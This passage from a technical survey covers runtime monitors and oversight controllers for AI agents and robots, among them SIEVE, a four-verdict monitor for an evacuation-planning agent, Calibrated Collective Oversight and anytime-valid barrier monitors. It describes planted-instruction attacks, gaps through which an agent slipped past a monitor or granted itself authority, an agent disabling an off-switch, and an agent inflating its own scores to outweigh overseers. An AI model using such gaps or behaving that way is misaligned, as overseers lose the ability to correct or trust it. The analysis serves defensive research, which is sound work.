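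These actions should have received an undetermined verdict, but SIEVE gave them high scores. Seventy per cent of the score depends on whether the task seems to require the action, and a forged instruction makes it seem so. A lower source value could have reduced the score only slightly, because its weight is 0.1. The tests kept this value fixed because the tasks were too short to build up a history for each source.

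The researchers also had a language model rewrite the attacks with knowledge of the scoring rule and of how SIEVE had judged the originals. The share that succeeded rose from 5.9% to 7.5% (24 of 320). The model had only one attempt at each rewrite, so this does not show how SIEVE would fare against an attacker who kept trying.

### Separating guesses from definite violations

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with four possible verdicts, so that a guess is never presented as an established fact. The main example is an agent that plans casualty evacuations for a military medical unit. One of the monitor's components checks where aircraft and records may go, another checks the order and timing of events, and a third reads the text of documents.

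From best to worst, the verdicts are satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The overall verdict is the worst that any component returns. The older four-valued scheme uses similar names, but there "presumably" means that later events could change the verdict, while here it means that the verdict rests on a guess. The rules in this system concern only the past and present, so later events cannot overturn a verdict. If the system added a rule that depends on the future, such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", the monitor would have to track both kinds of doubt separately.

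Suppose the agent tries to send a record to a partner who is not allowed to receive casualty details. If the record is officially marked as containing such details, the verdict is "violated". If only certain words in the text suggest it, the verdict is "presumably violated". The default policy blocks the action in the first case and refers it to a person in the second. A stricter policy blocks both, but the log still shows which refusals were based on a guess.

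The separation seems to have a gap, because the label "presumably" can disappear when one component's guess becomes another component's input. In one test, an aircraft with a protective medical marking crosses the front line carrying ammunition, which is mentioned only in the free text of its manifest. The default policy refuses the crossing as a definite violation of the rule about protected status. But the evidence for the ammunition appears to come from the same kind of keyword match that is treated as a guess elsewhere.

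*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes a related division of work but reports no experiments. Language models would suggest missing facts and likely next events, and a formal monitor would discard any suggestions it could not verify and return to its ordinary rules.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate runs for the evacuation agent. The default policy stopped eight attacks, the stricter policy stopped all nine, and neither blocked a legitimate run. Removing any one of the monitor's three components let at least three attacks succeed. In 400 scenarios with randomly varied details, the complete monitor missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. These results are statistically compatible with true rates of up to 1.8% for misses and 2.0% for false alarms.

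The researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, which makes the monitor look better than it might against an outsider's attacks. They got the same results when they repeated the tests with supply convoys, but those attacks deliberately copied the structure of the evacuation attacks. Their text check is a fixed list of keywords, which an attacker can avoid by using other words.

The tests also provide more evidence about combining the components than about the extra verdicts. Only one of the nine attacks led to an overall verdict of "presumably violated". In a further test, a scripted planner tried to deliver casualty records quickly without knowing the rules. It broke a rule in 77% of 400 runs without the monitor and in none with it, while deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. The abandoned deliveries were those in which the planner could not reach a permitted facility. None of the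 verdicts in these runs was a guess, so the default and stricter policies gave the same results.

In a small test, a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, was attacked with planted instructions. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. But the test also showed a drawback that the earlier results do not, because the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when there was no attack, compared with 2.4 when there was one. The model could often choose another route after a refusal, so a refused call did not necessarily mean a blocked task.

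### Failures that produce no undetermined verdict

Kekatos and colleagues also tried to bypass the monitor, and two of their three tests found serious faults. Three tools could place a record in a new location without going through the location check. An agent could therefore open a channel to a forbidden partner before a protected record existed, then create the record there. An agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record, and the monitor accepted this.

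In both cases, the monitor either checked nothing or found the rule satisfied, so it never returned an undetermined verdict. The researchers fixed the faults by testing every tool that can place a record and by accepting authority only from someone other than the agent. They do not claim to have found every such gap.

The way a monitor handles missing values can hide the same problem. This monitor counts any statement about an object's location as false if the object has no location. A record that does not exist yet is therefore never "outside its permitted area", which is sensible. But if a record exists and its location is missing from the monitor's data, the same rule counts the missing location as evidence that the agent has complied. A designer who wants undetermined verdicts has to distinguish an object that does not exist from one whose location is unknown.

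### Facts known only with some probability

A monitor may also have partial knowledge of a fact, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely a file is to be sensitive. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) use such estimates to calculate how likely a violation could be, without assuming that the facts are independent.

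In one example, an agent uses a tool to redact confidential details from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The agent leaks confidential data if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the tool fails.

If the three facts are independent, the second route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool may fail precisely on the kind of details that file A contains. In the worst case, every failure occurs when file A is sensitive, which raises the probability of the second route to 0.1. If these failures also never coincide with a sensitive file B, the two risks add up to 0.3. A rule that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow the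 transfer if it assumed independence, but block it if it used the worst case.

The same facts also give a lowest possible risk of 20%, because the tool might fail only when file A is not sensitive, which leaves only the risk from file B. The risk therefore lies between 20% and 30%. The monitor could report that this is too high for a threshold of 10% and acceptable for one of 40%, but at 25% the verdict is undetermined. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use only the upper figure, so their monitor treats the undetermined case as unsafe. If nobody knew anything about file B, the upper figure would be 100%, and the monitor would block the transfer at any threshold.

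Applying a threshold to each fact separately discards information. Suppose two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing secrets, and the agent wants to send text based on both. With a 50% threshold for each message, the monitor would classify both as harmless. But the chance that at least one contains a secret is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

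Assuming independence can also understate the risk. If the redaction tool is run twice and each run independently has a 10% chance of failing, both runs fail only 1% of the time. But if the tool misses the same name on both runs, the risk stays at 10%.

An exact worst-case calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and 20 facts have more than a million combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster method that tracks the probabilities of single facts and pairs. They prove that its result is never below the exact worst case, although it may be higher and cause extra false alarms. They report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

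The guarantee depends on the probabilities for the individual facts. The researchers suggest estimating a tool's failure rate from tests and using the upper end of a confidence interval. They assume that an attacker cannot change this rate. A document written to fool the classifier or an agent that learned which details the redaction tool misses would break that assumption.

### Abstentions that do not track errors

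An undetermined verdict is useful only if it occurs more often when something is wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this for a monitor that abstained, withholding the agent's answer, after the second failed tool call or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and answered questions using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools.

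Gurram first scored the answers by comparing their wording with a reference text. On 600 tasks, the monitor abstained on about a third and reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of this reduction came from giving fewer answers, since abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%.

The references mostly described the task without giving the correct answer, so Gurram rescored the runs with a program that checked the tool calls, their results and the values in the answer. This was possible for 475 tasks, and the monitor had abstained on 186 of them. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of these 186 wrong. Since it got about 70% of all 475 tasks wrong, abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

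The monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 86 tasks that the unmonitored agent got right, compared with about 56 for random abstention. Part of the difference may come from variation between runs, since two identical runs of this model score differently on about 15% of tasks. Even so, the result gives no evidence that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

Under the original scoring, repeated tool errors were a much better reason for the monitor to abstain than unsupported numbers. When the monitor abstained because of repeated tool errors, the unmonitored agent was wrong 85% of the time, compared with 56% on average. When it abstained because of an unsupported number, the agent was wrong only 24% of the time, partly because the check counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

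This study measured wrong answers, not safety violations, and a monitor for violations could do better or worse. A designer can still compare such a monitor with random abstention by checking whether the share of undetermined actions that would have been violations is higher than the base rate. If the two are about equal, sending the undetermined actions to a person will catch about as many violations as sending a random sample of the same size.

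### Choosing a response

The trigger can respond to an undetermined verdict by blocking the action, asking a person, gathering the missing fact or letting the agent proceed. Among the monitors covered so far, shields for partial observation block the action, SIEVE can ask the user, and the enterprise monitor in the first section counts the verdict and lets the agent continue.

Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being a violation. The loss is 100 for missing a violation, 1 for blocking a safe action, 1 for a review by a person, and 0.1 for a lookup that settles the question.

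| Response | Average loss | Average loss if a block also forfeits a reward of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5 | 5 |
| Block | 0.95 | 19.95 |
| Ask a person who can settle the question | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a person who knows no more than the monitor | 1.95 | 6 |
| Look up the fact | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the fourth row, the trigger adds the burden of a review without settling whether to proceed or block. The reward reverses the ranking of those two options but does not affect the lookup, which still ranks first. A designer who provides a reliable lookup can therefore often avoid weighing reward against risk.

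A lookup helps only when the cause is a missing fact, and only if neither the agent nor an attacker can alter the source. In SIEVE's 19 failures, reading the calendar event again would have returned the same false instruction. If the rule is ambiguous, someone with authority over it needs to decide what it means, and recording that decision can prevent the same question from coming up again. If the only uncertainty is about what will happen later, the agent can proceed as long as the monitor can still stop a later violation. If the monitor has failed, it can try again while the action waits, provided that waiting is safe. Reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, so a system that sends them every case will soon leave some unanswered.

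How the trigger responds to undetermined actions also affects what an agent learns. If these actions always go ahead, an agent trained to seek reward can gain by choosing actions that the monitor cannot judge. Blocking them gives the agent a reason to choose actions that the monitor can check. This is a reason to block undetermined actions or gather evidence about them during training, even where letting a single one through would do little harm.

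### When every option breaks a constraint

More information does not help if no available action satisfies all the constraints. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) gives the example of a simulated drone ship with urgent orders to return to base. Twenty nautical miles from port, the ship receives information that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back.

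The ship has enough fuel for 40 miles, which lets it go back 10 miles and still reach port. A sailor lost at the far end of the search area is 35 miles from port, so a rescue would require fuel for 50 miles, plus fuel for the search. In that case, the ship can attempt the rescue or return safely, but not both. A monitor with perfect information would detect that each option breaks a constraint, and a trigger that blocked every violation would leave the ship with no permitted action.

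Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with policies that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning to base. They varied this weighting and the fuel safety margin. The most cautious margin led to fewer rescues whatever the weighting. Some intermediate policies achieved many rescues and usually brought the ship home, but in some runs they turned the ship back after it had found the sailor.

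Jones and colleagues argue that people would find this unacceptable, because finding the sailor creates a duty to complete the rescue. They propose a policy under which the ship turns back when fuel runs low only if it has not yet found anyone. Otherwise, it returns after the rescue. This policy did nearly as well in the simulation. They did not survey people, so their claim about what people expect rests on their own judgement and earlier research on rescue.

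Under this policy, learning a fact changes what the constraints require. If an agent earns reward only for returning to base, the policy could also encourage it to avoid finding the sailor. A trigger that asks the agent to look for missing information may therefore need to check that the agent has searched properly.

Jones and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. The sailor's position is unknown, but searching can reveal it. In another of their simulations, a pirate attack succeeds 95% of the time if nobody intervenes. No search can reveal in advance whether a particular attack will succeed, so the ship has to act on the odds. An undetermined verdict caused by lack of knowledge is a reason to gather evidence, while one caused by chance calls for a limit on acceptable risk.

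Sometimes an agent can postpone the search without losing the chance to do it. In a case that Jones and colleagues describe but did not simulate, the ship spots an unidentified object adrift just as pirates threaten a merchant vessel. If the ship stopped to inspect the object, it would be too late to stop the pirates, but if it left, it might never find the object again. The ship sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates, and can then return to inspect the object.

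## Weighing the agent's expected gain against overseers' concern

The designer of the drone ship's policies had to choose in advance how to weigh a rescue against a safe return. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to adjust such a weighting while the agent runs. The method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), uses several weaker but trusted models to oversee a stronger agent. It weighs the agent's expected gain from an action against these overseers' concern about it, and gives the concern more weight after each observed violation.

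### Choosing between candidate actions

In each situation, the agent has a few candidate actions, one of which must be a conservative fallback, such as waiting or asking the user. The agent gives each candidate a score U(a) for how well it serves the task. The overseers, which can be small language models or simple programs, also score every candidate. CCO then adds up how far each overseer's score for the action, qᵢ(a), is from the same overseer's score for the fallback, a₀:

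Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(a₀)|.

This total difference stands for the overseers' concern. CCO takes the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ · Δ(a),

and breaks ties in favour of the fallback. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the concern counts. At zero, the agent does whatever it scores highest.

Suppose a coding agent with a credential problem scores asking the user, its fallback, at 0.2 and deleting a storage volume and creating a new one at 0.8. Deleting then has a gain of 0.6. Five overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 1.5. The fallback is chosen when 1.5λ is at least 0.6, which means λ is at least 0.4.

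A third candidate can win in between. If requesting a new access token has a score of 0.5 and a total difference of 0.4, the results are:

| λ | Ask the user | Request a token | Delete the volume | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Delete the volume |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | Request a token |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.40 | Ask the user |

CCO's closest equivalent to an alarm is a step at which the penalty changes the agent's choice. The larger the gain, the more concern is needed to change it. At λ = 0.4, an action with a gain of 0.6 loses to the fallback if its total difference is 1.5 or more, while one with a gain of 1.2 loses only if the difference is 3 or more.

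### The origin of the penalty

The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed for agents whose reward function may be wrong. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, its designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. The method therefore penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals.

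The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could collect from that function if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between Qᵢ(a) and its value for doing nothing, divided by a scaling term. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty.

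The extra reward functions do not have to describe what the designers want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated functions were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, or from bumping into a person. Turner and colleagues explain that random functions work because the ability to pursue one goal usually depends on the same things as the ability to pursue others.

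The method penalises both gains and losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, because staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. However, an agent using the simplest version still disabled an off-switch in one test. An agent that waits one step can disable the switch at the next, so comparing single steps shows almost no difference between waiting and disabling it immediately. An agent using a version that simulated nine steps left the switch alone.

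CCO also compares single actions with a fallback, so it can have the same weakness. In the earlier example of an agent that emails customer records outside the company, the total difference may be small at each step before the email unless the overseers' scores account for later steps.

Turner and colleagues set λ by hand, usually to 0.67. With λ above 1, the agent never completed its task by reaching the goal. They suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes useful, but this doesn't set any particular limit on violations. Overman and Bayati allow any numerical scores in place of the Q-values and adjust λ automatically.

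### Adjusting the weight after each loss

After each action, CCO observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no violation. The designer sets a target rate α and a step size η, and the weight changes by

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α).

With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Nineteen safe steps cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one step in 20 is a violation.

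The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for making decisions based on imperfect predictions. The method extends adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that widens a range of predicted outcomes after a miss and narrows it after a hit, by adjusting the decision itself instead of the range. In one of the paper's simulations, a controller changed the speed of a conveyor belt according to how often a robot failed to grasp an item. It kept average failures within the 5% target without using a model of how speed affected the failure rate.

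Their guarantee requires the decisions to be "eventually safe", meaning that some setting of λ keeps losses low after a limited number of steps. Lekeufack and colleagues note that such a setting may not exist in general. Overman and Bayati prove that it exists for CCO if the fallback never causes a loss and every other action has a total difference above zero. Under those conditions, a high enough λ causes CCO to choose the fallback in every case.

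### The bound on the violation rate

Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λₙ the weight after n steps. Adding up all the changes and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λₙ − λ₀) / (ηn).

The average can therefore stay above the target only if λ keeps growing. Let λ_safe be a value at which no violating action can beat the fallback in any situation. Once λ reaches it, violations stop and λ falls, so λ can never rise more than one step size above λ_safe. As long as λ₀ does not start above that level either, this gives

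average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1) / n.

In the example, λ_safe is 0.4 if deleting the volume is the only violation the agent ever considers. With λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the last term is 5/n, so the bound is 10% after 100 steps and 5.5% after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

The extra violations can all come at the start. If the agent can only delete or ask, it deletes at each of the first five steps, because the weight λ is still only 0.38 at the fifth. The weight then reaches 0.475, and the agent takes 16 safe steps. After that, it deletes once in every 20 steps for as long as it runs. Overman and Bayati use a similar example to prove that no general bound for this rule can be much tighter.

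Starting at λ₀ = 0.4 would prevent the initial burst and lower the bound after 100 steps to 6%, but a designer rarely knows λ_safe in advance. This starting value also would not prevent the later violations, because CCO relaxes after every safe step. As long as the agent prefers some violating actions, the controller raises the violation rate when it is below the target and lowers it when it is above.

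The rule can make λ negative after a long safe period, and the formula then rewards actions for differing from the fallback. A designer can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, as Overman and Bayati did in their software tests.

### Comparison with a fixed weight

Overman and Bayati compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without harming animals, which are common in summer and rare in winter. The two agents had nearly equal violation rates, 22.9% and 22.5%, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, while the one with the fixed weight earned 62. The adjustable-weight agent's violation rate also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points against 1.3.

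In two 70-step runs, the adjustable weight led to less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88). It led to more harm in winter (55 against 19), though the agent also visited more cells (36 against 19). Total harm was slightly higher with the adjustable weight (116 against 107). The loss in this test recorded only whether the agent harmed any animals at a step, so harming several counted the same as harming one.

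### Results in text games

The main test for sequences of decisions used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures for studying conflicts between reward and ethical behaviour (introduced by Pan, Chan and colleagues in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, 2023). At each step, the player chooses among about five actions. Overman and Bayati used two of the games and ran each setting 10 times for 100 steps.

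The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each action's expected reward from 0 to 10. Five overseers ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and loyalty on the same scale. The games have no action for doing nothing, so the fallback was the action with the fewest violations. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 labelled each action for 13 kinds of violation, such as stealing and deception. The loss was the number of violations beyond the fallback's, so the agent incurred no loss when every option had the same number.

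| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | *Pendragon Rising*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

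The violation rates are close to the targets. At the 5% target the rate was 6.2%, which is only 1.2 extra violations per run. Overman and Bayati attribute this excess to the short runs, since 100 steps leave too little time for the effect of the initial violations to fade.

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much as the unconstrained agent, with roughly 40% fewer violations. The 1.5-point difference in their rewards means little because the reported margins for rewards in this game are 7 to 13 points. Oversight reduced reward more in *Pendragon Rising*. At the 10% target, the agent kept 76% of the unconstrained reward, but always choosing the fallback would have kept 57%. CCO obtained 44% of the additional reward available beyond the fallback.

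Sonnet 4.5 proposed the scores, chose the fallback and counted the violations, so any harm it failed to label had no effect on λ and does not appear in the table. The labels were also available before the agent acted, so a simple rule could have chosen the highest-scoring action among those with the fewest labelled violations and achieved a measured violation rate of zero. Overman and Bayati do not report how much reward this rule would have earned. CCO is more useful when violations can be detected only after the agent acts, which the games did not test.

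### Calibration and cost in software tasks

In 300 software tasks, some of the patches available to CCO were harmful. Without a penalty, 55.0% of accepted patches were harmful and the agent solved 29.0% of the tasks. With a 5% target, 5.0% of accepted patches were harmful and the agent solved 14.3%. Always choosing the fallback would have solved 12.0% of the tasks with no harmful patches.

Hitting the target is weak evidence that the overseers recognised harmful patches well. The equation for the average loss does not include their accuracy, and the loss will reach the target rate in the long run even with poor overseers if the proof's conditions hold. The overseers' quality affects how much useful work the agent can do at that rate.

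A rule that randomly took the agent's preferred patch on one task in 11 and the fallback on the others would accept harmful patches on 5.0% of tasks and solve about 13.5%. CCO solved 14.3%, or roughly two more tasks out of 300. At the other targets, its advantage over a similar random rule was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The overseers therefore seem to have added little in this test beyond limiting how often CCO used the agent's preferred patch.

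The same calculation is less exact for the games because each action affects later ones, but it favours the overseers more. At five of the six settings, CCO earned a higher reward than expected from random mixing.

### Large gains and weak concern

At any given λ, a large enough gain can outweigh the overseers' concern, because CCO uses a penalty and not a hard constraint. If deleting the volume had a gain of 6 instead of 0.6, the fallback would not score highest until λ reached 4. With λ starting at zero, that change would take 43 violations in a row instead of five. An agent can get the same effect by exaggerating the value of its preferred action, because it supplies the score U itself.

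Overman and Bayati show that a weight of B/κ is enough to stop violations if no action has a gain above B and every violating action has a total difference of at least κ. A designer can cap B by limiting the scale of the agent's scores, as in the games, where scores ranged from 0 to 10.

Overseers' errors reduce κ. Suppose the total difference for a violating action would always be at least 1.5 if scores were accurate, but each of five overseers can be wrong by up to 0.1 on any action. Each overseer can misjudge both the action and the fallback, so the total difference can fall by 1, to 0.5. The weight λ needed to stop an action with a gain of 0.6 then rises from 0.4 to 1.2. If each overseer can be wrong by 0.15, the difference can fall to zero, in which case no value of λ stops the action and the guarantee no longer applies.

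Lekeufack and colleagues suggest another design, in which the system would choose the most useful action whose predicted loss is below a limit, and the controller would adjust the limit. A large gain could not directly outweigh concern, because gain would affect only the choice among actions within the limit. The researchers did not test this version and say that it has no guarantee about how useful the chosen actions will be.

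### Differences that are not violations

The total difference measures how unusual an action is compared with the fallback, not how likely it is to break a constraint. If two overseers both score the fallback at 0.5, an action they both score at 0.2 has a total difference of 0.6, and so does one they both score at 0.8. When higher scores mean safer actions, CCO penalises the safer action as much as the more dangerous one.

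Turner and colleagues penalised changes in both directions because an agent that becomes more capable may also become harder to correct. That reason does not automatically apply to scores for honesty or harm. Overman and Bayati present the absolute difference as a way to combine overseers that disagree about what is good. A designer whose overseers all score safety could penalise only decreases in their scores. However, that penalty could be zero for some actions, and the proof would need to show that none of them are violations.

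Adding the differences also hides how they are distributed. The total is 0.8 whether one overseer's score differs by 0.8 because of a serious violation or five overseers' scores each differ by 0.16 because of an unfamiliar coding style.

The choice of fallback also matters. In the software tasks, Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing it with a target of 10%, and the rate of harmful patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. They conclude that the controller is robust to this choice, but their comparison omits how many tasks the agent solved with each fallback, so the effect on usefulness is unclear. The result also does not apply where no safe fallback exists.

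### Late, noisy and missing feedback

CCO learns only from the losses it observes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice accurate labels are often rare, or the available labels come from a judge that makes mistakes. They extend the guarantee to two kinds of imperfect feedback.

If each loss becomes known at most D steps late, the bound becomes

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + D + 1) / n.

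For the earlier example with a delay of up to 20 steps, the last term is 25/n, so the bound is 30% after 100 steps and 7.5% after 1,000. The delay therefore makes no difference in the long run, but the agent can repeat a violation many times before the first report arrives. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024), which applies conformal decision theory to groups of robots, also assumes that the truth becomes known after a delay. This assumption is reasonable for predictions about where a nearby robot will move, but a data leak may never be discovered.

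The other extension covers random errors in the observed loss that average out to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, they add no more than

σ · √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

to the original bound, where σ measures the size of the errors. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.2 after 10,000.

A judge's errors may not average out. If it misses 40% of violations and never raises a false alarm, the controller can hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 8.3%. For errors of this kind, Overman and Bayati's bound includes a permanent term equal to the maximum error. That term is 1 for a judge that can miss a violation completely, so the bound gives no protection. The missed violations may also all be of one kind, and an agent whose highest-scoring actions are violations of that kind would never cause λ to rise.

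False alarms lower the true violation rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant actions. With a 5% target, the true violation rate settles at about (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%. If the judge instead wrongly flags 6% of compliant actions, including uses of the fallback, the observed rate stays above the target even when the agent uses only the fallback. The weight then keeps rising, and the agent stays on the fallback indefinitely. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore be below the target for the agent to do anything else.

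### One catastrophe within the target

A target violation rate of 5% permits about 500 violations in 10,000 actions. If one of those actions deletes a production database and the rest are safe, the violation rate is only 0.01%. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the deletion raises λ by 0.095, and 19 safe steps cancel the increase. The designer can assign minor violations a smaller loss, but λ still changes only after the damage has occurred.

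A simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues shows that an average can mislead. A robot had to cross an area full of pedestrians while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With a step size of 50, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. A planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also collided. With step sizes of 100 or more, the controller reacted quickly enough to avoid collisions in this scene, but the guarantee covered only the average distance and did not require collisions to be avoided.

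Overman and Bayati accept this limitation, saying that CCO is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitors that check the risk of each action, as the Bayesian guardrail does. One way to combine them is to remove any action that could cause irreversible harm from the list of candidates before CCO compares their scores. The agent's expected gain then cannot put the deletion back on the list, whatever the value of λ.

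## Robot monitors: limiting false alarms and testing whether alarms help

As in the first section's example, false alarms add up over a run. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt about 87% of safe 200-step runs. A designer who knows the run's length in advance can compensate by setting a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.025% per step keeps the chance of any false alarm over 200 steps to 5% or less, but the stricter threshold misses more violations, and the 5% limit fails if the run goes on for longer.

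*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that limits false alarms over a whole run, however long it lasts. The monitor accumulates evidence that a robot's safety certificate is wrong, rather than judging each step separately.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B meant to show that a system will probably stay in its safe region. It gives every state a number and has to meet three conditions:

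- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
- From any state in the safe region, the average value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

If all three hold, the chance that the system ever leaves the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. A robot that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving.

In one of the paper's test systems, a number x must stay between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies x by 1 − x² and by a random factor whose square averages 1. The average of x² therefore never rises, so B(x) = x² is a valid certificate. Runs start with x between −0.4 and 0.4, where B is at most 0.16, so the chance of x leaving the range from −1 to 1 is at most 16%.

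For a complex system such as a robot arm, researchers usually train a neural network to act as B. They can build the first two conditions into the network. The third can fail in states the training runs did not cover or after the environment changes, so the monitor tests that condition.

### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that B will rise. If B changes by δ, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λδ, where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose λ before seeing the change, and λ cannot exceed 1/B, so the stake never falls below zero. For example, if B is 0.20 and λ is 4, the stake grows by 20% if B rises to 0.25 and shrinks by 20% if B falls to 0.15.

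If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the stake does not grow on average, however λ is chosen. By Ville's inequality, the theorem behind the Bayesian guardrail's guarantee, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. An alarm set at that level therefore has at most a 5% chance of sounding falsely during the whole run. Lowering that limit to 1% would require setting the alarm at 100 times the starting value.

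The 5% limit applies to each run separately, because the stake resets to 1 at the start of each run. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 100 runs to 5%, the designer could raise the threshold to 2,000, but this makes each invalid certificate harder to detect.

A limit on false alarms does not ensure that the monitor detects anything, since a monitor that never bets never raises a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows how the size of the bet determines the delay in detection. In one example, a model gives an agent's move a 65% to 85% chance of success, but the true chance is 95%. One bet multiplies the stake by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. It is fair under the model because even at 85%, the highest success rate the model allows, the average multiplier is 0.995. At the true rate,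 the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of about 0.045 per step, so the stake reaches 20 after about 67 steps (ln 20 / 0.045). A bolder bet, which multiplies the stake by 1.18 after a success, has a higher average return but loses the entire stake at the first failure.

Kurečka and colleagues also compared three monitors that all kept false alarms below 5%. The monitors missed 5.0%, 15.8% and 21.5% of the runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm.

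The monitor for barrier certificates bets more when B has been rising steadily and nothing when B has recently been falling, which preserves the stake during a long decline. Recent changes count for more than old ones, because otherwise an early fall in B could hide a later rise. A simpler method always bets the maximum, 1/B, which makes the stake equal to B divided by its starting value. Its sensitivity therefore depends heavily on that starting value. If B starts at 0.001, the alarm goes off when B reaches 0.02, but if B starts at 0.04, the alarm goes off only when B reaches 0.8.

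### A threshold that changes during the run

If a run can last at most K steps, the designer can vary the threshold over time. At step t, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches

20 · a^(K − t).

A patient monitor, with *a* above 1, needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm at the start. This suits a drone that wobbles briefly after take-off. An impatient monitor, with *a* below 1, raises alarms more easily at the start, which suits a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The table shows the settings that Cao and colleagues tested.

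| Setting | Threshold at the start | Halfway | At the end | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1,092 | 148 | 20 | 5% |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Impatient | 7.4 | 12.1 | 20 | 13.6% |

The researchers prove that a threshold set in advance can guarantee the 5% limit in all cases only if it never drops below 20. So a designer who wants earlier alarms than the constant threshold gives has to accept a weaker limit.

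### Tests on three systems

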